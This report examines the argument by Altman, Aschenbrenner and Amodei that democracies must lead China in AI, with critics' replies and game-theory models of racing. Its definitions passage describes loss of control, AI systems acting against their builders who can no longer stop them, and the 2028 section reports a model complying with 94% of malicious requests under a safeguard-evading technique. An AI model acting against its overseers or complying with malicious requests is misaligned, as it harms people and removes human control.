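# The democracy-versus-autocracy case for leading in AI, as made by Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

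## Where the framing came from and what Altman's op-ed said

Some leaders and former staff of American AI companies argue that democracies must build the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and above all before China does. They hold that the main choice about AI is whether democracies or authoritarian states will lead in it, a claim this report calls "the framing". They believe AI will soon be strong enough to shift the balance of power between countries, and that a government with the best AI could repress its own people or threaten its neighbors far more easily than is possible now. If that is right, many policies follow, from building data centers quickly at home to keeping advanced chips out of China. Critics reply that China may not be racing to build such AI, and that talking about a race helps to start one.

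Sam Altman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei made the case in texts published within five months of each other in 2024. All three have worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where Altman is chief executive. Aschenbrenner worked there on methods for controlling AI smarter than people until April 2024, when OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak of information, an allegation he disputes. That June he published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness", and soon afterwards he founded a hedge fund of the same name that bets on the growth of AI. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which he runs and which makes the Claude models. He made his case in October 2024, in part of a long essay on the good that AI could do.

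Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which covers roughly this range. An intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement, is very fast progress from AI building better AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them, and those people can no longer stop them.

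Other terms concern the rivalry with China. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the country. A lead is the number of months the second-placed side needs to match the first side's best AI. Export controls are US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. They matter because AI companies need large numbers of these chips ("compute") to train and run their models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, which is a way to catch up with less compute. Pacing is Amodei's word, from 2026, for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

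### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

American worry about losing an AI contest to China dates from 2017. That year China's State Council, its cabinet, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. US technology and defense circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea from May 2026. In a sponsored magazine article, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the new contest with the space race. Also in 2017, Altman invoked a Chinese AGI project when he sought government money from US intelligence officials.

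The worry became official advice in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among those behind the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

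ChatGPT came out a month later, and a stronger form of the worry then spread among US officials: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to reach it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a dominance that nobody could undo. This last idea separates the 2024 texts from ordinary industrial rivalry. A country that falls behind in cars or solar panels can catch up later, but if the first country to reach AGI keeps its advantage for good, the others never can, and a lead of a few months could justify almost any sacrifice.

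### Altman's two futures

Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. The short piece opens with a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies advance an AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it", and one in which governments or movements that do not share their values "use AI to cement and expand their power". The next sentence, "There is no third option", became the piece's best-known line, and Ma quotes it in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024).

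Each of these futures combines two separate things, who leads and what the leader does with the lead, so more than two outcomes are possible. A democracy could lead and keep the benefits for itself or for a few of its companies. There might be no meaningful lead on any side, or rivals might agree on limits. Altman gave no reason for ruling out these outcomes, but nearly everything else in the op-ed depends on doing so, because a reader who accepts only two futures will accept almost any measure that makes the worse one less likely.

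Next comes the claim that the American lead is insecure. Altman wrote that authoritarian governments will spend "enormous amounts of money to catch up and ultimately overtake us". His support for this consists of two statements by the rivals themselves: Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030. Neither carries much weight as evidence. A target in a plan from 2017 shows ambition, but it does not show how much China was spending by 2024, or whether it was spending on AGI at all. On money, a Stanford count that Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) cites gave the United States over $67 billion of AI investment in 2023 and China close to $8 billion. (The count is of private money, so it misses what the Chinese state spent directly.)

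Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world is evidence of what one authoritarian leader believes about the stakes, but not of Russia's ability to win. Altman's argument depends on Putin being right about the stakes, because the contest matters much less if leading in AI does not bring a country anything close to that power. The op-ed's largest premise therefore rests on a quotation from a man whose judgment Altman otherwise gives readers no reason to trust.

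Altman was more specific about what authoritarian states would do with a lead. In passages from the op-ed that Axios (2024) printed along with an interview, he predicted that they would keep "a close hold" on AI's benefits in science, health and education to strengthen their own power. He also predicted that they would force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their citizens, and build "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries.

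Of these predictions, the one about cyberweapons has held up best, at least as to what AI can do. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find software flaws and chain them together without human help, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, points out that the CCP would have had first use of such a system if a Chinese company had built it first. The prediction about user data is missing a step. A government can already demand data from companies that operate on its territory, but Altman did not explain how better AI would help it get data from companies that don't.

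The record so far does not fit well with Altman's prediction about a close hold on AI's benefits. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model of frontier-level ability, with open weights, meaning that anyone may download and run the numbers that make up the trained model. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that OpenAI was selling closed models that summer. This doesn't refute Altman, because his prediction was about governments that had *taken* the lead. A company that is behind also has commercial reasons to give its work away, and it may lose those reasons once it is ahead. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese companies were already starting to keep their best models to themselves. Still, it is at least odd that the "democratic" future is the one defined by open access when the Chinese company released its weights and OpenAI sold closed models.

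Altman's explanation of the existing lead is also in some tension with his warning that autocracies will buy it. He wrote that democratic AI is ahead "because our political system has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics". If free institutions produce the lead, one would expect it to be hard to buy. The explanation and the warning could both be true if freedom gives a head start and money closes the gap, but he would have to say how much each matters, and he did not.

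### The four measures and what OpenAI stood to gain

Altman used the two futures to argue for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, and he listed four things it had to get right. The argument was not new in 2024, as GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* observed, but his recommendations were more detailed than before, and each was also relevant to OpenAI's business.

He began with security, arguing that American companies should protect their data centers so that hackers cannot steal training data or model weights, and that the government should help develop the protections. A rival that copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, so a lead is worth little if the weights can be stolen. The threat was real. In April 2023 a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stolen information, a theft that OpenAI kept private and that became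 public only in July 2024. OpenAI also stood to gain from the proposal, since weights and data are among its most valuable property and the government would share the work of guarding them. GZERO Media reported a criticism from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies stealing it from the people who created it.

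Altman wrote that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI", and he compared the data centers and power plants he wanted with the fiber-optic cables that had put the United States at the center of the digital revolution. He promised jobs and a "new industrial base", and he called for a new generation of AI researchers and engineers. OpenAI probably has the most at stake in the infrastructure proposal, because it cannot train or sell its models without such facilities and somebody has to pay for them. Altman had already toured the world to raise trillions of dollars, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024). He also chaired Helion Energy, which is trying to produce power from nuclear fusion.

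In November 2024, OpenAI used the op-ed's best-known line in a fundraising argument. In a blueprint for American AI infrastructure, OpenAI (2024) estimated that global funds held $175 billion, which would flow to either US-backed or China-backed projects, and added that, as its chief executive had noted, "there is no third option". The op-ed had made that claim about the political future of the world. Within four months, the company was applying it to investment, where many other options exist.

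Altman's third measure was "commercial diplomacy", by which he meant clarity about export controls, foreign investment rules, and which chips, training data and code are allowed in the data centers that other countries are building. He wrote that the aim was to export "the values that the technology upholds" as well as the technology itself. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, written in July 2026, remarks that controls on rivals combined with active exports to friendly states also fairly describe OpenAI's addressable market. Every member of the coalition is a possible customer. Clear rules would also protect a company from building something abroad that Washington later forbids.

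Altman was vaguest on global norms. He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian nuclear energy, or one like ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the internet's naming system. He also suggested a fund in which countries committed to safe AI would pool their money. The two bodies are very different, since only the IAEA sends inspectors. This part of the op-ed benefited OpenAI mainly by proposing nothing binding in the near term. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, made that complaint the day the op-ed appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, its director called the safety component "vaporware" and said that Altman was asking for investments that would benefit his business while "not calling for any immediate regulation".

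The IAEA is hard to fit into either of the futures Altman offered in 2024, because it is an example of enemies governing a dangerous technology together. It began work in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a later op-ed, in the *Financial Times*, in which Altman himself named the IAEA among the precedents for a forum that would guard against "unsafe racing". The forum would still be US-led, but if rivals accepted its rules, it too would be hard to fit into either future.

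Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology sector does when it wants a subsidy. That seems a fair reading of the program, but it doesn't refute Altman's case, because a policy can be good for both OpenAI and the country. The Center for AI Policy itself agreed with him on cybersecurity and clear export controls. Altman's self-interest should still make readers less willing to take his claims on trust, and he asks them to do that with his two weakest claims, that there are only two possible futures and that leadership in AI is worth what Putin said it was. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who wrote at greater length, tried to argue for some of this.

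### The main texts, June 2024 to November 2026

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness"; its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* holds that superintelligence will give a decisive military and economic advantage.
- 25 July 2024: Altman's op-ed appears in *The Washington Post*.
- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains an AI advantage and offers others its benefits in return for joining.
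- January 2025: Amodei defends export controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettles markets with a cheaply trained model.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turns to the risks of AI and counts AI companies among them.
- May 2026: Anthropic's *2028* calls for a democratic lead of 12 to 24 months, and *Transformer* publishes its critical history of the race.
- 1 July 2026: Altman proposes a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times*.
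- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for international tools to slow AI development.
- September 2026: Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress while keeping the American lead.
- 13 September 2026: Bauschard, in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.
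- 17 September 2026: Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on AI and repeats that authoritarian states must not build it first.

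## The argument that democracies must hold a lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei reach much the same conclusion as Altman, but they give more of the reasoning. Neither sets it out step by step. Put together from their texts, it goes like this:

1. Superintelligence, or something close to it, is only a few years away.
2. The country that has it first will have decisive military power over countries that don't.
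3. An authoritarian government with that power could make its own rule permanent.
4. China is able to catch up, even if it is behind now.
5. A treaty to hold back would not survive a close race, because each side would have too much to gain from breaking it.
6. A long lead would give democracies time to make the technology safe, and a short one would not.

Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei conclude that democracies should get well ahead of China in AI, and stay ahead until they can set the terms on which everyone else gets the technology.

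The first four premises explain why someone might dread a Chinese lead, but they don't show that anyone should race. An agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence would also remove the danger. The premise about treaties rules this out, and the premise about safety addresses the objection that racing is itself the main danger. A reader who doubts either premise could accept all the others and still prefer an alternative to seeking a lead.

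Aschenbrenner wrote in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, gave 2027 as the likely date for such AI.

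If they are right, controls on chips need to work for only a few years. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview later that year, he acknowledged that the controls might stimulate China's chip industry. So if powerful AI did not arrive until 2040, the controls could leave China with a strong chip industry by then.

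### Aschenbrenner on military power

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show the military advantage of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, though an attacker normally needs three to five times the manpower of an entrenched defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

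He then argues that superintelligence could open a gap of that size quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 or 30 years he attributes to the coalition.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's further claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. At the same rate, two months would amount to roughly two years of progress, and an army with equipment two years newer does not usually win a war in 100 hours. A lead of months would be decisive only if AI went from about human level to far beyond it in that time. Aschenbrenner calls this plausible, and his argument against treaties depends on it. Amodei is more doubtful. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he argued that experiments, hardware and laws limit how fast even a brilliant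 AI can change the world, and that AI building better AI will matter less than one might imagine.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty, because a country that is far behind can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would get through. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome this deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders shot down 99%. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. This is probably the most speculative part of the military case, because the leading country would have to be extremely sure of its defenses before it ignored such a threat.

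### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China would make extraordinary efforts "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He compared it with Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. His premise is about what China could do, rather than a claim that it was already racing to build AGI, and he asks the United States to plan for the worst case.

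Aschenbrenner saw two ways for China to compete in AI, and thought it could pursue both. One was to outbuild the United States. He thought China could make adequate AI chips, though at a higher cost, and that electricity and construction would be the tighter limits. A trillion-dollar computing cluster might need 100 gigawatts of power. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had hardly grown.

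The other route is to steal the algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and that the American advantage in them might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He thought security at American companies was so weak that Chinese spies could easily steal them. One objection is that stolen methods are useless without the practical skill of the engineers who developed them. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese companies already know how to run large training projects, and that somebody could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call.

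Aschenbrenner worries even more about theft of the model weights. If China copied an AI able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions. While the weights are easy to steal, building faster at home gains the US little, so he puts securing the AI companies ahead of everything else.

### Permanent rule and the reply about values

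Every dictator so far has needed people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse or rebel. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end that dependence. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems would use nearly perfect lie detection to check each citizen for disloyalty. Coups and popular uprisings, which have ended many dictatorships, would no longer work.

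Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he does *not* know what the right values are. Free societies can experiment, compete, and notice and correct their mistakes. On this view, a permanent dictatorship would be a disaster even if its rulers meant well, because nobody could correct their mistakes. He expects the objection that his case is only an American's preference for American values, and denies that he fears dictators because "our values are better".

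This is one of the best arguments in the chapter because someone with no attachment to the United States could accept it. But it favors whichever side stays open to correction, so it supports a democracy only while that democracy does. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who held superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He hopes the United States will rely on "the wisdom of the Framers".

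### Why he rejects a treaty, and what the lead is for

Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". His reasoning, most of it in a footnote, depends on what a country could gain by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each. If one side had secretly built some more, the other could still have destroyed it, so the agreement was stable. If both had gone down to zero, a country that secretly built a few bombs would have dominated everyone, so each side would have had reason to cheat first.

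Aschenbrenner thinks AI is like a world without nuclear weapons. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that ran a secret crash program would win, and no government would trust another not to start one. This argument holds if a few months are enough and the program can stay secret. A 100-gigawatt cluster would be hard to hide, although a country with stolen model weights might need a much smaller one.

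Aschenbrenner argues that without a treaty, safety depends on how large a lead the United States has. With a two-month lead, fear of China would push it from human-level AI to vastly smarter systems within months, with no chance to slow down if something looked wrong. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time. For example, it could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend.

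In Aschenbrenner's plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence themselves. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know that they had lost. His model is the nuclear settlement, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for nonproliferation, backed by American military strength.

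The deal has two weak points. First, China would have to trust an unenforceable promise of noninterference from a country that could by then easily destroy its forces. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between equals because the temptation to break it is too great, yet a country with complete dominance would have even less to fear from breaking its word. Second, he proposes the deal partly to prevent rivals from attacking each other's superintelligence clusters, but the danger of such attacks would be greatest in the months before he is willing to offer it. In another footnote, he writes that rivals will have a strong incentive to attack before one of them gains a permanent lead.

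### Amodei's entente strategy

In "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. Human conflict has two sides, and AI can help both. If anything, he thinks it may help autocrats more, because it should be very good at propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls the failed hopes that free trade would make China more liberal and that the internet would favor democracy.

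Amodei therefore proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

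Amodei presents all this as his "current guess". In a footnote, he writes that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organization with close ties to the US government, and that the paper lays out roughly the plan he describes. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published that December, similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its co-authors included RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Eric Schmidt, who had led the 2021 commission on AI. It has a different title, so it is probably not the paper Amodei meant.

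Amodei hopes for more than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks that once democracies control the best AI, AI might come to favor democracy everywhere. Those democracies could supply people in autocracies with information and AI services that their governments could not block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

### The case after DeepSeek

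In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheaply trained model that came close to the best American ones in some respects, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 strengthened the case for chip controls, which many people thought had failed. When a given level of AI gets cheaper, he reasoned, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model. Efficiency therefore makes each chip more valuable, and a China that was good at using chips would be more dangerous with millions of them.

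Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He doubted this balance would last. He argued that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base, so parity in AI might end in Chinese dominance. He gave no figures for this. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. He added in a footnote that the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that they should still get AI's benefits in science and medicine.

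Amodei supported export controls despite chip smuggling. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of chips can be hidden, but $100 billion's worth is hard to hide. This is a reasonable defense of export controls, but it also supports the view that inspectors could police a treaty, because chips on that scale would be hard to hide from them too.

Amodei doubts a treaty for a different reason than Aschenbrenner, who thinks the structure of the race would defeat one. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the evidence of danger from AI was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. He advised people who wanted a pause to make finding such evidence their "number one task". One sufficiently frightening demonstration could therefore remove his objection.

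In the interview, he also gives his clearest account of the lead as a safety margin. If the United States were two years ahead, which he thought was the most anyone could achieve, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be ahead. A country can widen its lead by going faster, which leaves less time for care, or by holding back its rival. He likes export controls because they widen the lead without taking away that time. He also accepts the usual objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, so he thinks export controls would make regulation at home easier.

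### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic was by now making the argument in its public policy work. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate hearing on the company's behalf that decisions made now would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states build these systems. The company published its fullest version of the argument in May 2026, in "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership".

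Anthropic makes Aschenbrenner's point about repression more soberly. Authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that need. The paper's example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a scale that people alone could not manage. This is good evidence that machines can carry out surveillance, but weaker evidence that they can replace human enforcers, because the police who act on the information are still human.

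The paper argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the good scenario, Chinese companies don't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster. Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". The bad scenario is therefore close to the situation at the time of writing, but with much more powerful AI. If the lead was only several months, Amodei's six months of safety work would have used up most or all of it.

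Anthropic also argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese companies take less care than American ones, but they don't show that either would take more care if the gap were wider.

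In one respect the paper is more cautious than the texts of 2024. Anthropic avoids the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. If nobody wins for good, a country that falls behind can recover, and the case for extreme measures is weaker. Anthropic asks for fairly ordinary measures: tighter chip controls (including on Chinese use of data centers abroad), a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and promotion of American AI exports. The last two would also help Anthropic against its competitors.

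### Where the three authors differ

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge of building superintelligence. In Situational Awareness he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project, perhaps with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. He doesn't trust start-ups to keep out Chinese spies, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command something more powerful than a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that a lead over China won't help safety if American companies spend it racing each other, so somebody must be able to make them all slow down together. Amodei and Altman, who both run AI companies, would leave building AI to companies. Amodei wants companies and democratic governments to cooperate closely, and he wants ordinary law to hold the companies to the same rules. Altman's op-ed asked for a partnership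 in which the government helps with security and infrastructure.

The three also differ in what they offer China. Altman's op-ed offered no particular bargain. Aschenbrenner would let the CCP go on governing China as it likes if it gave up superintelligence. Amodei's offer is more generous in one way, since he told ChinaTalk that American companies could sell China the use of their models for drug research or energy while blocking military requests. But it is much harsher politically, because a coalition that promotes democracy and gives dissidents AI tools that no censor can block threatens the CCP's survival. The party seems unlikely to accept those terms unless it has no choice.

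Altman did not say when the coalition should approach its rivals. Aschenbrenner would wait until victory was certain. Amodei would widen the coalition gradually, and in the 2025 interviews he already supported talks with China and had some hope of a narrow agreement on loss of control. Because he expects the lead to be two years at most, he thinks the United States will eventually have to negotiate some form of international governance, and he wants it to start planning for that while it is still ahead.

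## Whether there is a race, and whether talk of one speeds it up

Aschenbrenner asked the United States to plan for the day when China "wakes up to AGI". His critics worry that this planning will itself prompt China to take AGI seriously. They also doubt that China and American companies want the same things from AI, and they point out that many of the people who warn of a race have a commercial interest in AI.

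Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI, accepts that the United States and China compete in AI. But in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, he calls it a fiction that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He considers the story dangerous because it could come true, since a government that hears its rival planning for permanent dominance has a reason to start its own program. He and Cave had already treated talk of a race as a risk separate from the race itself in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018).

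The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest has no finish line and that a lead in AI shrinks as rivals learn from the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner is supposed to do next if it gets AGI a year or two before China and then stands by while China catches up. Arbel and Tokson think the winner could keep its lead only by crippling China or threatening to.

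They discuss one possible exception, self-improving AI, which might compound its advantage. But they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Aschenbrenner's case rests on that exception, so the dispute about whether the race has a finish line is largely a dispute about the intelligence explosion.

### Would Aschenbrenner's essay itself rouse China?

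The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essay might alert China to AGI. Aschenbrenner agreed that this was a difficult tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. The political commentator Richard Hanania objects that the essay could influence China's leaders even if Xi Jinping never reads it. If American officials come to see AI as mainly a military matter, Chinese officials may too, because governments often follow their peers instead of working out what would serve them best.

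Hanania uses genetics as an example. Some Americans predicted that China, lacking Christian scruples, would soon be engineering gifted children. When He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists were outraged and China sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks China would have acted differently if Western governments had spent the previous twenty years calling genetic enhancement a security issue. That may be true, but AI already has commercial and military uses that editing babies' genes doesn't, so China has more reasons of its own to pursue it.

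The critics' claims that China isn't racing to AGI and that talk of a race is self-fulfilling are also hard to reconcile. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, so if China still isn't racing to AGI, nine years of talk have not been enough to make it start. The self-fulfilling prophecy is easier to defend when it is about what governments do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each escalate in response to the other.

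### How competitors trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why competitors might knowingly accept more danger. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

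Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. Enmity is 0.5, so each team values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0.5. The leader wants to be careful and sets its safety at 0.8, which gives it an 80% chance of success if it wins the race. The second team can win the race by setting its own safety just below 0.5. It would then have about a 50% chance of success, for an expected value of about 0.5. Letting the leader win has an expected value of only 0.4 (80% of 0.5), so the second team will cut corners and win the race.

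To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.6. The second team would then have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3. Holding back is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team no longer gains anything by cutting corners. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

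| Gap between the teams | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Both sides can use these numbers. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the gap removes the danger, which supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's argument for a long lead. But at a gap of 0.3, doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, with no change in the technology. Anyone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship will put the enmity close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, although people have held that attitude. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when the slogan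 was "Better dead than Red".

In the model, the gap that matters is the one to the nearest rival. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that there is a race to AGI, but that it is among American companies. If so, a long lead over China does little for safety while a second American company is close behind. There may be less enmity between two American companies than between two governments, which would help somewhat.

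Later models differ on whether fear of a disaster slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both players race however large the disaster would be. The disaster would hit both players whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect how each compares moving first with moving second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with nearly the opposite result, in which two companies race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high.

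The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, learning about rivals can lower or raise the danger, because teams may discover that they are far apart and relax, or close and start cutting corners.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race responded to how safely their opponent had played, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This complicates the argument for a lead. If Chinese companies behaved like the participants, a wide gap might make American companies more careful and Chinese ones more reckless. The 2013 model with known capabilities leaves out this danger because the second team never wins, so its carelessness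 harms nobody. However, a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments.

All these models also assume that the players gain by winning. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the many people building AI very fast may be making a mistake, since speed may not be their best strategy even on selfish grounds.

### Who has promoted the story

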